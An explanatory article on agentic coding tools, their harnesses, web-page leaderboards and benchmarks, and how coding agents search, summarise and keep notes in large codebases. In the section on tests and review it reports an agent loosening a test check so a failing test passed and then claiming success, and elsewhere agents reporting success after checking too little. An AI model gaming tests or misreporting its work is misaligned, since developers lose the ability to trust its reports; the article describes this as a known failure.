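# Agentic Coding on Large Codebases and the Competition among AI Developers

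## Two kinds of coding task and the tools that do them

In agentic coding, an AI model works on a program much as a programmer would. It searches the existing code, edits files, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Agentic coding grew out of simpler tools that completed a programmer's line or answered questions about a function. By the end of 2025, it was among "Big AI's fiercest competitive battlegrounds", according to the year-end review *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*. The same models can also write a complete web page in reply to a single request. Treating these two abilities as one causes much of the confusion about which developer is ahead.

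### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing and code, that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, are all language models. They process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common word is usually one token, a rare word is several, and a line of code is roughly ten. Developers also price their models by the token. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5 when it released the model in July 2026, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026).

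A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines this limit, the context window, as the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call to the model. The model cannot see the contents of a file outside the window at that moment, however important the file is.

On its own, a language model only produces text. It acts on a real project through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "run this test" or "show me this file", that the surrounding software carries out. The software adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. A coding agent is a language model that runs in this loop and can read files, edit them, run commands and act on the results. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions, the memory and the rules for when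 to stop.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a developer asking for a bug fix in the login module. The agent reads several files, runs the tests to see which ones fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a style error, and runs the tests one last time. The model chooses each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects the output, manages permissions and ends the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that these phases blend together. OpenAI points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and their results can use up the whole context window.

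Any comparison of coding tools needs to distinguish the model from the harness. Anthropic's glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it, but Claude Code can also run other companies' models. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks large programming jobs, ran three Chinese models (Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) inside Claude Code. So when somebody reports that "Claude Code" failed at a job, the fault may lie with the model, the harness, or how the two fit together.

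A repository is the folder that holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results, for example that a booking made for Tuesday appears on Tuesday. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues read and discuss before anyone merges it into the main version. On a team, a coding agent normally submits its finished work as a pull request.

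Tests and review catch different problems. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that makes a tool for supervising agents, opens with an agent that has to fix a failing test. The agent changes a function, the test passes, and the agent reports success. The developer looks at the changes and finds that the agent also loosened the check that had caught the bug. The test suite can no longer reveal this because the test now passes, but a person reading the pull request can still see it.

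### Task A and Task B

Two invented tasks serve as running examples. Task A asks for an interactive solar-system page with orbiting planets, a control for the speed of time, and a panel of facts that appears when the visitor clicks on a planet. The model does this by single-shot generation, meaning it gets one prompt and writes the whole page in one response, without running or revising it.

Task A is close to a real demonstration. SpaceXAI published a simulation of the universe and solar system that Grok 4.5 had built from a 34-word prompt. The prompt specified adjustable time, realistic motion, and three.js, a library for drawing three-dimensional scenes in a browser. It left nearly everything else open, including the colours, the scale, the choice of moons and the layout of the controls. There was no earlier page, so Grok 4.5 did not have to match an existing design or preserve behaviour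 that visitors relied on.

But an agent can respond to one prompt in several steps. Given the same 34 words, it could open the page, see that Saturn's rings covered the speed control, and move the control. By December 2026, agents in at least one major product could launch desktop applications to check their changes visually, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) describes. Task A excludes such checks to isolate what a model can do in a single pass.

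Task B is to add time-zone support to a company's web service, so that all users can see and book appointments in their own local time. The service has 400,000 lines of code, several years of history, paying users, a database of their appointments and a test suite. Its scheduling feature stores times without a time zone, because the first customers all lived in one country.

That request is shorter than the solar-system prompt, but it leaves far less undecided. Somebody has to find every place where the service reads, writes, compares or prints a time: the booking screen, the reminder e-mails, the calendar export and the interface the mobile app depends on. They also have to work out which time zone the old appointments were in and then convert them.

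Repeating appointments can shift when the clocks change. A weekly meeting at 09:00 in Berlin takes place at 08:00 universal time in winter and 07:00 in summer. If the new code stores only the winter meeting's universal time, the meeting will move to 10:00 in Berlin when the clocks change in March. A test suite written before anyone considered time zones will probably miss this error. It may also contain tests that fail after a correct change because they depend on the server's local time.

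At ten tokens a line, the codebase is roughly four million tokens. Most of it has nothing to do with scheduling, and part of the job is finding the few thousand lines that do. The steps also depend on one another. How times are stored determines what the conversion, the e-mails and the export have to do, and a bad choice may only show up twenty edits later. A long-horizon task is one with many dependent steps like these, and it typically takes a skilled person hours.

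### Length and existing code

Unlike Task A, Task B is long and starts from existing code. If a model does well on A and badly on B, the comparison alone does not show which difference is responsible. A short task on existing code and a long task that starts from scratch are therefore added to separate the two effects.

| | Little or no existing code | Large existing codebase |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Task A: the solar-system page | Correcting one known wrong line in the 400,000-line service |
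| **Long** | Writing a complete parser for the C programming language from its published standard | Task B: time-zone support in the same service |

The parser is a real task from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A parser is the part of a language tool that turns source code into a structure a computer can work with. The agent receives the standard, a task description, a fixed list of the functions it must provide, and a tenth of the tests. It writes everything else, with no existing code to constrain it, and the evaluator checks the submission against tests the agent has never seen. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tasks of this type require 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code and would take an experienced developer weeks to months.

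Their estimates for other benchmarks show that the number of lines in a solution is only loosely related to the time a person needs to write it. HumanEval, a 2021 set of small self-contained exercises, has solutions of about ten lines that take minutes. RepoBench tests the completion of code inside an existing repository. Its items need ten to a hundred lines but take only seconds to minutes, despite all the surrounding code. SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from existing projects, requires ten to a thousand lines and hours to days. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they show that ten lines can take minutes in one setting and hours in another, so line count is a poor measure of how long a task takes.

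The one-line fix in the table is also a short task only because somebody already knows which line is wrong. If people know only that some reminder e-mails go out a day late, the change may still be one line, but finding it could take an afternoon.

Task A has the opposite problem. A web developer might need a day to build a handsome solar-system page by hand, but the task counts as short here because the model can write the page from top to bottom without having to learn anything along the way. Human working time is usually used to measure a task's length, since nobody has a good way to count dependent steps. It works well enough for most work inside a codebase, but it probably overstates how difficult polished pages of a familiar type are for a model.

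The two kinds of task also become more alike as a project grows. Zhang and colleagues found that as their agents' codebases got larger, reading code replaced writing it as the main bottleneck. An agent that starts with an empty folder is working in an existing codebase within days, even if it wrote every line itself. Its work is still easier than Task B because there are no users to upset, no old data to convert, and no decisions made by people who have since left the company.

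### From autocomplete to agents

The tools reached this point in about five years. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot in 2021. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Programmers use this kind of completion throughout the day in large codebases, but each suggestion is tiny and a person checks it immediately.

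Chat came next, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers could now describe a problem in plain language and get back a whole function or page, but they had to supply the relevant code and copy the answer into the project themselves. Anthropic's glossary distinguishes chat assistants, which return text that the user must apply, from agentic tools, which can read files, run commands and make the changes themselves. A chat assistant suits Task A quite well, but in Task B it leaves the user to do the searching, pasting and testing, which make up most of the work.

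Cognition AI introduced Devin, an early coding agent, in 2024. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* credits it with raising the best score on SWE-bench from 1.96 to 13.86 percent, though later agents scored far higher. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out late that year and made it easier for agents to plan. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025. It ran on the developer's own machine at first, while OpenAI's Codex app ran in a browser and helped popularise agents that work on remote computers. By the end of 2025, these products could split a long job among several sub-agents, each with its own context window. Typically, one sub-agent set up the work and tracked progress while others wrote the code.

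Some products went through all of these changes under one name. Cursor, announcing that it had become part of SpaceX, described its path as leading from completing the next few lines of code to "AI teammates" that can take on real work. A separate market developed for Task A. Lovable, Replit and Vercel let people with little or no programming experience build web applications from scratch, and they usually host the applications too.

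### The main products and their owners

OpenChamber's guide covered 36 tools in September 2026. Some are editors, in which the developer watches the code change. Others run in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and some are hosted app builders. Five products matter most for the competition among the large companies.

| Product | Owner in December 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
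| Claude Code | Anthropic | Agent that began in the terminal |
| Codex | OpenAI | Agent for the terminal and the cloud |
| Grok Build (formerly Cursor) | SpaceX | Code editor and terminal agent |
| Antigravity | Google | Code editor with agents, launched in November 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, through GitHub | Began as autocomplete; now also has chat and agents |

Some of these tools' names have had more than one meaning. "Codex" was the 2021 OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot before it was a product, and OpenAI has since also used the name for a series of coding models. Until 30 November 2026, "Grok Build" meant a terminal tool from SpaceX's AI unit, while the editor Cursor, which SpaceX had bought in August, kept its own name. Now both are called Grok Build. The editor kept its agent harness, which, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*,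 had made it popular. AlternativeTo reports that the terminal tool now runs on that harness too. Anything written about "Grok Build" before December 2026 is therefore about different software from what most Grok Build users have today.

The company that owns a coding product also doesn't necessarily own the model inside it. Grok Build's terminal tool accepts models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A programmer using SpaceX's product may therefore be paying for, and judging, a model that one of SpaceX's rivals trained.

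## Generating a web page from one prompt, and how people judge the result

Task A uses single-shot generation, in which the harness only passes on the prompt and displays the result, so the result depends almost entirely on the model. A web page normally combines three languages: HTML lists the contents, CSS sets their appearance, and JavaScript makes them move and respond. While writing this code, the model has to predict whether the fact panel will cover the speed control.

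The solar-system program is fairly standard. It uses three.js to create a scene with a camera, a light and a sphere for each planet. About sixty times a second, it moves each planet a little further along its orbit and redraws the scene. On a circular orbit of radius r, a planet at angle θ sits at the point (r cos θ, r sin θ), so the time control only has to change how fast θ grows. When the visitor clicks, the program finds the first planet on a line from the camera through the pointer and opens a panel with that planet's text. Three.js has a ready-made function for finding the planet.

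The model has to invent the rest, and it can't draw everything to scale. If Neptune's orbit filled a screen 1,000 pixels wide, the Sun would be about a seventh of a pixel across and the Earth about a thousandth. Nearly any proportions that look good will do. But in Task B, each old appointment took place at one particular time, so a conversion can look plausible and still be wrong.

Task A is also easy to learn from public code. Beginners often build a solar system as an exercise in three.js, and the facts about the planets are in any encyclopedia. Most new websites are also built on a few frameworks, which are sets of ready-made parts and conventions. One of them, Next.js, had 7.2 million weekly downloads in early 2025, according to Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote. The same patterns therefore recur often in a model's training data. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from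 the Chinese company Z.ai, took first place in a web-design ranking in June 2026. Udinmwen (2026) credited templates and familiar front-end patterns in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. Visitors to a solar-system page have little reason to mind if it resembles many others.

Single-shot generation still fails in some basic ways. Arena found models importing libraries that did not exist and writing code that would not compile. One such mistake can leave the screen blank, and the model gets no feedback about the error.

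### App builders

Lovable, Bolt (from StackBlitz) and v0 (from Vercel) also start from a short description, but they put much more software around the model. These builders typically start with a prepared project, install the libraries the code needs, and run the result. If that fails, they can return the error message to the model for another attempt. They can also add a database to save what visitors enter, and host the site at a public address. These products are coding agents, because the model may answer several prompts before anything appears, even though the user types only one.

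The repair loop improves the result. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) describes an agent that gets feedback from screenshots of the site and from a second agent that clicks through it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, it significantly outperformed Bolt.diy, an open-source relative of Bolt, and two general coding agents. These models are old, but the comparison holds the model constant, so the gain came from the software around the model.

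### Two anonymous pages and one vote

Arena launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. A visitor types a request such as "Build a basic chess game", two models each write an app, and the visitor tries both and votes. The options include a tie and "both bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking.

Arena told the models to build every app with React, a library for building interfaces, TypeScript, a stricter version of JavaScript, and Tailwind, a collection of ready-made styles, and to fit all the code in one file. The programmer Simon Willison observed that these requirements made the leaderboard in effect a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind. The instructions also promised the model a $1 million tip for good work. Visitors most often asked for website designs, games and copies of existing sites. Many clicked on a sample prompt,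 so Arena removed the duplicates, which cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 and barely changed the rankings.

InfoQ (2025) covered the successor, Code Arena, that November. Arena now lets models create, read and edit files, run commands and revise their work over several steps, and it started a new leaderboard instead of merging in the old votes. By July 2026, users could also request apps with databases and full backends (the parts that run on a server). The current "WebDev" ratings therefore come from short agentic jobs, though people often cite them as evidence about one-prompt pages.

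Design Arena, a rival founded in 2025, also hides the models' identities. To compare app builders, it sends each one the same prompt in a single request and pairs the results at random. Investor research by Sacra describes separate leaderboards for models, builders and coding agents. By 20 November 2026 the site had 23 rankings, covering categories from websites and games to office documents (Rozier, 2026, *Web design*).

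The research platform *BigCodeArena* (2025) extended the idea beyond web pages to ten programming languages. It let people run the programs because long stretches of code are extremely hard to judge by reading. It collected more than 4,700 comparisons this way.

### From votes to ratings

One vote records which of two pages one person preferred. To turn thousands of votes into a ranking, Arena and Design Arena both use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating, R. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

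P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A leads B by d points, the predicted chance that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead gives about 64 percent, a 200-point lead 76 percent, and a 400-point lead 91 percent. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating of 1,800 is meaningful only in comparison with the other ratings.

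People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. Arena's original chatbot leaderboard did use Elo, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, explains that Arena switched from Elo because most models don't change between votes, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter.

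LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the "64 percent" can include ties as well as outright wins. In WebDev Arena's early data, 26 percent of votes were ties. At that rate, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 51 votes in 100, lose 23 and tie 26. Roughly two-thirds of the ties, or 18 percent of all votes, were "both bad." A tie between two broken pages affects the ratings exactly as a tie between two excellent ones does. A high rating therefore means that people preferred a model's pages to its rivals' pages, even if many of the model's pages didn't work.

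A single rating also averages over very different requests. In the same data, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked near the bottom for games and much higher in other categories, so its overall rank would have misled someone who only builds games.

### Testing the pages automatically

Researchers also test generated sites without voters. Early benchmarks such as Design2Code gave the model a screenshot and measured how closely the page it generated resembled the original. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) points out that visual similarity doesn't show whether the buttons work. Later benchmarks test the page by operating it.

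| Benchmark | Size | How it grades a page |
|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Bench (2025) | 101 site descriptions, 647 test cases | An AI agent clicks through the site; another model rates its appearance |
| FrontendBench (2025) | 148 prompts with tests | Scripts operate the page in a browser |
| I-WebGenBench (June 2026) | 201 scientific web applications | Scripts probe the controls; a model that reads images judges quality |
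| WebIGBench (June 2026) | 103 pages, 871 actions | An automated pipeline checks both appearance and behaviour |

For Task A, a test case might be to click on Saturn and check that a panel of facts about it opens. WebGen-Bench used GPT-4o to write such cases from each site's description. *WebGen-R1* (2026), a study of models trained for this kind of work, compared its own model with 15 others on WebGen-Bench and gave separate scores for function, appearance and whether the page displayed at all. Separate scores are useful because a page can do well on one of these and fail another.

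In both benchmarks from June 2026, models were better at making a page look right than at making it work. In *I-WebGenBench* (2026), models reliably produced complete-looking interfaces that compiled, but they struggled to make the interactive parts work together. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026), which introduced WebIGBench, reports a pronounced gap of the same kind across six models. An example in Task A would be a page with beautiful orbits and a speed control that does nothing.

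The gap may be smaller for the best models of December 2026, since both studies came out before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. I-WebGenBench also tested no Claude models because of limited budget and access, although Claude models lead the public votes.

Automated graders also have biases. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans do. WebGen-Agent's evaluation used GPT-4o to grade appearance, which may have favoured pages that GPT-4o wrote. Checking whether a click had the right effect is more objective. WebIGBench's automatic matcher agreed closely with human judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

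### What voters can and cannot see

Voters see a page for a few minutes on their own screens, usually as its only user. They notice ugly colours, overlapping text, a button that doesn't work or a game that doesn't enforce its rules. On Code Arena, they compare each app's design, how well it works, how easy it is to use and how closely it matches the request.

Suppose the request is for a shared notes app with user accounts. The voter signs up, writes a note and sees it in the list. However, the server may be sending everyone's notes to every browser and relying on the page to hide other people's notes. Anyone who inspected the traffic could read them, but the voter sees the same list as in a secure app. The app may also fetch every note in the database on each visit, which feels instant with five notes and could become unusable with half a million.

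Voters also have little reason to consider how easily the next programmer could work with the code. WebDev Arena required models to put their code in one file, so they got no credit for dividing it sensibly. Code Arena shows the code and the database, but it only requires voters to preview both results before voting.

Tests written by specialists can catch some of these hidden faults. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a long-established web framework, gave models 21 programming tasks. Every model solved six of them in every run. Models solved a task on erasing a user's account, inspired by European privacy law, in only 8 of 24 runs. A voter who pressed "delete my account" and saw a confirmation would probably have been satisfied. The hardest task involved deleting embedded images, where a visible bug hid a second one.

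Defenders of preference voting can fairly reply that appearance is part of the job. Design Arena's founders complain, on Y Combinator's *Design Arena* page, that models able to pass bar exams "still generate UIs with white text on a white background". That makes a page useless, and no security audit would catch it. Working out what somebody wants from a 34-word prompt is also a skill, and a test only covers what its writer thought of. A model that spaces out the planets so that people can click on them meets a need the prompt didn't mention. For Task A, a prototype or a page for a village fête, a quick human judgement covers most of what matters, but it covers much less for Task B.

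The founders also argue that without a benchmark there is no pressure to improve. That pressure now exists, and it pushes developers to improve whatever voters notice. AI companies test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena's FAQ presents this as a way for votes to influence "which models move forward". Arena also sells evaluations to these companies, a service that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that uses these votes to pick among versions will tend to choose the one that makes the best first impression, though neither the testing nor the sales make the votes dishonest.

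### How close the leaders are

The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes Arena's rankings every week. The table uses the WebDev ratings for 23–29 November 2026 from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), with win rates calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Expected win rate of Fable 5.2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,822 | – |
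| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,820 | 50% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,769 | 58% |
| 7 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1,761 | 59% |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1,752 | 60% |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 1,745 | 61% |
| 29 | Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI unit | 1,639 | 74% |
| 30 | Mimo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 1,637 | 74% |

Anthropic has a modest lead here. People shown a page by Fable 5.2 and one by GPT-6.2 Astra would probably prefer the OpenAI page about four times in ten, counting ties as halves. Even a page by Mimo V2.6 Flash would probably be preferred to Fable 5.2's one time in four, and Mimo costs $0.28 per million output tokens against Fable 5.2's $40. That is a strong argument for using Mimo if someone needs a simple page and can ask for three versions.

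Small differences in the table deserve little attention. Fable 5.2's rating fell 14 points in one week earlier in November, IT之家 reported, and its margin of error was still 15 points either way. A University of Michigan (2025) study found that Bradley-Terry ratings can overrate newer models when some models have been compared more often than others. Arena has since added a reweighting step to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

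The test's setup can affect ratings as much as the model does. In WebDev Arena's early days, Arena tested the same models with and without a requirement to return their code in a fixed format. Ratings were between 13 and 89 points higher without the requirement. By comparison, 77 points now separate first place from tenth.

Voting sites can also rank the same models differently. On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 1,654 and GLM-5.2 at 1,593. Within a week, Udinmwen reported that GLM-5.2 had overtaken Fable 5 on Design Arena's ranking for HTML pages. Both rankings could be right, since the sites had different voters and prompts.

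The closest match to Task A is AA-3D, a set of 55 tasks in which models build interactive three-dimensional scenes. Fable 5.2 led it on 10 November with an Elo score of 1,271, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204 and Opus 5.5 had 1,202. If AA-3D uses the usual 400-point Elo scale, Fable 5.2 should beat either of them about 60 percent of the time.

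Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are practically tied on Arena's web page leaderboard but clearly apart on its separate leaderboard for agents. IT之家 reports agent scores of 27.44% for Fable 5.2 and 19.12% for Opus 5.5 on a measure Arena calls net improvement, with margins of error that don't overlap. The two leaderboards use different scales, so the gaps can't be compared numerically.

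## How a coding agent works through a large codebase

Unlike the model in Task A, a coding agent can correct its own mistakes. In Task B, this ability helps only if the agent finds the right code among 400,000 lines, tests more than the part it changed, and can still use what it learned at step 10 when it reaches step 150.

### The loop

The core of a coding agent is short:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + the user's request

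repeat until the step or time limit:
    if history nearly fills the context window:
        history = shorten(history)
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop                        # the model considers the job done
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)     # search, read, edit, test ...
        add result to history
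```

The loop has no fixed stages for searching, planning or testing, and the run ends when the model replies without a tool call. The loop doesn't check whether the job is finished, so a run can end with the model incorrectly reporting success.

Real harnesses add safeguards. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could switch on and off. It blocks edits to any file the agent hasn't read and ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row.

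The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history at every step. That history opens with instructions and tool descriptions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured these at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness whose only tool is a command line.

### Task B, one step at a time

A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, results and edits. This invented example shows the start of Task B. The service stores appointment times in a database column called `start_time`, and its server runs on German time.

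| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and searches the code for `start_time` | 212 matches in 61 files |
| 2 | Reads the booking code and its tests | Times have no zone; the tests assume German time |
| 3 | Writes a plan: store universal time, convert it for display, convert the old appointments, check e-mails and calendar export | – |
| 4 | Edits the code that saves and displays a booking | No syntax errors |
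| 5 | Writes and runs a test in which a user in New York books 09:00 and sees 09:00 | Pass |
| 6 | Runs the whole test suite | One failure, in billing: a customer who cancelled in time has to pay a late fee |
| 7 | Reads the billing code | It compares the appointment's time with the server's clock |
| 8 | Changes billing to use universal time for both, and reruns the suite | Pass |
| 9 | Looks for other code that reads appointment times the way billing does | Finds the reminder e-mails, and carries on |

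The billing failure comes from the one-hour difference between German winter time and universal time. The new code stores a 09:00 winter appointment in Berlin as 08:00 universal time. Suppose the customer cancels at 08:30 German time the day before, 24.5 hours ahead. Billing subtracts the local cancellation time, 08:30, from the stored appointment time, 08:00 the next day. It gets 23.5 hours and charges the fee for cancelling with less than a day's notice.

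The test in step 5 could not catch this because it only covers booking. If the agent had stopped there, it would have reported success and the company would have started overcharging people.

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou et al., 2026) records a real case of the same kind. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, had to fix a bug in sqlglot, a library that translates between dialects of the database language SQL. It changed code that many dialects share, ran the tests for the dialect in the bug report and stopped when they passed. The change had broken ten other tests. In a second harness, the same model began with a similarly broad fix, but it reran more tests and found that one for another dialect now failed. It then confined the change to a smaller part of the parser.

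Agents often start editing too soon. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs by 15 models, the newest from late 2025, on tasks in existing codebases. In 63 percent of failed runs, the agent had read fewer than three files before its first edit. Models that averaged at least eight tool calls before editing succeeded in 60 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for models that averaged fewer than four. However, the second group included weak models such as Llama 4, which would probably have failed many of these tasks however much they had explored the code first.

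### Finding the right code

The search in step 1 missed billing because the billing code never mentions `start_time`. It calls a helper function, `begins()`, which reads the column and returns the time. Text search finds only the words the agent thinks to search for, but it needs no preparation and always shows the current code.

An embedding index can find code that uses different words from the search query. The indexing software cuts the code into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "when does the appointment start" could then turn up `begins()`. The software has to build the index before the first search and update it as the agent edits the code.

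A dependency graph records which parts of the program use which others. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, CodeGraph. Given a function, CodeGraph lists its callers, the functions it calls, and everything a change to it could affect. It can also list the tests that cover a file. A search for the callers of `begins()` would have led directly to billing.

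*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 coding agents, found seven kinds of search among them. Only one agent gave the model embedding search as a tool. Agents that let the model choose its own steps tended to rely on general-purpose tools instead of a special index.

The evidence on whether an index is worth having is mixed. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same harness with and without an index, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python. The index combined text search, embeddings and a call graph. With it, the agent solved 50.4 percent of tasks, up from 41.9 percent. The first five files the agent went to included one that needed changing in 84.5 percent of runs, up from 44.3 percent.

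The team tested its own harness, so the "off" version may be a weak baseline. OpenCode, an independent open-source harness that relies on text search, solved 45.3 percent of tasks with the same model. Chance could explain the difference between that and 50.4 percent. The indexed version cost less, though, at $2.30 per solved task against $2.92.

Other comparisons conflict. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), agents using embedding search answered 65.2 percent of questions about codebases correctly, against 46.2 percent when a sub-agent ran text searches and reported back. Embedding search also cost less than half as much per correct answer. But in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), Codex with text search scored 83.2 percent at locating the code to change, against 59.5 percent for LocAgent,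 an agent built around a code graph. In the same study, an agent given an optional call-graph tool on 20 tasks mostly kept using text search.

These results are compatible if an index works best as an addition to text search. LocAgent built its agent around the graph, while Bhola and colleagues added an index to an agent that kept all its usual tools. The case for adding an index is strongest where text search typically fails. In the LocAgent comparison, agents using text search sometimes stopped at a function's callers and never reached the private code that did the work.

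### Rules nobody wrote down

Some of what the agent needs to know for Task B won't appear in any search result. Suppose a programmer decided years ago that an appointment at 00:00 means "closed all day". Nobody documented this, but the booking screen and the mobile app both check for it. When the agent converts the old appointments, midnight in Berlin becomes 23:00 on the previous day, and every closed day turns into an ordinary late-night appointment. An employee who had worked there for a year would probably know the rule, but the agent has to notice that suspiciously many appointments start at midnight and ask why.

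Distant dependencies can be just as hard to see. The company's accountant might run a monthly report using a script that is in another repository and reads the database directly. That script wouldn't appear in the main service's call graph, and the service's tests wouldn't cover it. The agent could break the report while every test passes, and the accountant would find the error weeks later.

Coding agents can mishandle connections between files even within one repository. Zou and colleagues used RefactorBench, a set of tasks that restructure existing code, and scored the requested change separately from the clean-up it required elsewhere. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 passed 94.6 percent of the checks on the requested change and 87.0 percent of the clean-up checks. It passed 82.7 percent of the clean-up checks on imports, the lines that let one file use code from another.

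A mostly correct solution can also fail because of a small requirement. On one IDE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of 12 tests in all five attempts, so none solved it. Mateega and colleagues think the models most likely missed an output format or an unusual case. A human programmer might fix that in ten minutes, provided the tests show that something is wrong.

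### Shortening the history

The agent's history grows with every file it reads. When it no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to remove something.

The simplest method deletes old tool results. For example, the agent may read the booking code at step 2, and by step 60 the harness has replaced that text with a short note that it was there. The agent loses the contents but can read the file again. A variant stores the deleted text so the agent can retrieve it.

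Summarising goes further, using a separate call to the model to condense the early steps into a few paragraphs. The summary might include "reviewed how appointments are stored" but omit the rule about midnight, because it didn't seem important at the time. The agent would then no longer know there is a rule to look up.

Fan and colleagues tested these methods with four open-weight models: three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and Mistral Medium 3.5. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. They also tested four context window sizes. Without shortening, a run ended when the context overflowed the window.

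| Context window | Runs that overflowed without shortening | Average gain from shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 78.7% | 35.7 points |
| 64,000 | – | 15.9 points |
| 96,000 | – | 5.5 points |
| 128,000 | 8.7% | 2.7 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4 percent of tasks in the smallest context window when its history was not shortened, and between 51 and 58 percent when it was. The choice of shortening method mattered much less than whether the history was shortened at all. The cheapest method on average was to delete old tool results first and summarise only if the history was still too long.

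Storing deleted text so that agents could retrieve it later brought no benefit. Success rates were about the same as with plain deletion, and in more than half of the set-ups with this option, no agent ever retrieved anything.

The gain at 128,000 tokens was small, but most of these bug fixes fitted into the window anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much forgetting would harm a job that overflowed the window ten times.

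### Notes kept in files

An agent can also save what it learns to notes outside its context window. StateHarness, the system that Zou and colleagues built on top of Claude Code, has the agent keep files on the current problem, past decisions and test results, failed methods, and connections between parts of the code. The harness copies the current problem and recent events into a short brief that the agent consults as it works.

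In Task B, the connections file might record that billing and the e-mails both depend on `begins()`, and that the agent has fixed only billing. Before certain risky changes, such as deleting a file or changing how other code calls a function, StateHarness also searches for code, tests and documentation that the change might affect. If the agent seems stuck, a new model session reads the notes and suggests what the agent might have overlooked.

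Zou and colleagues compared StateHarness with plain Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both.

| Tasks | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: series of restructuring tasks | Series fully completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| | Clean-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: five software tasks | Mean score, out of 1 | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: 37 series of related bugs | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
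| | Working tests broken | 16 | 23 |

The clean-up result is the most convincing, since clean-up is what the notes are for. The rise in completed series from 29.4 to 35.3 percent could come from a single series, because 5 and 6 out of 17 would give those percentages. On ChainSWE, StateHarness fixed more bugs but also broke more tests that had passed before, which a company with paying users might not accept.

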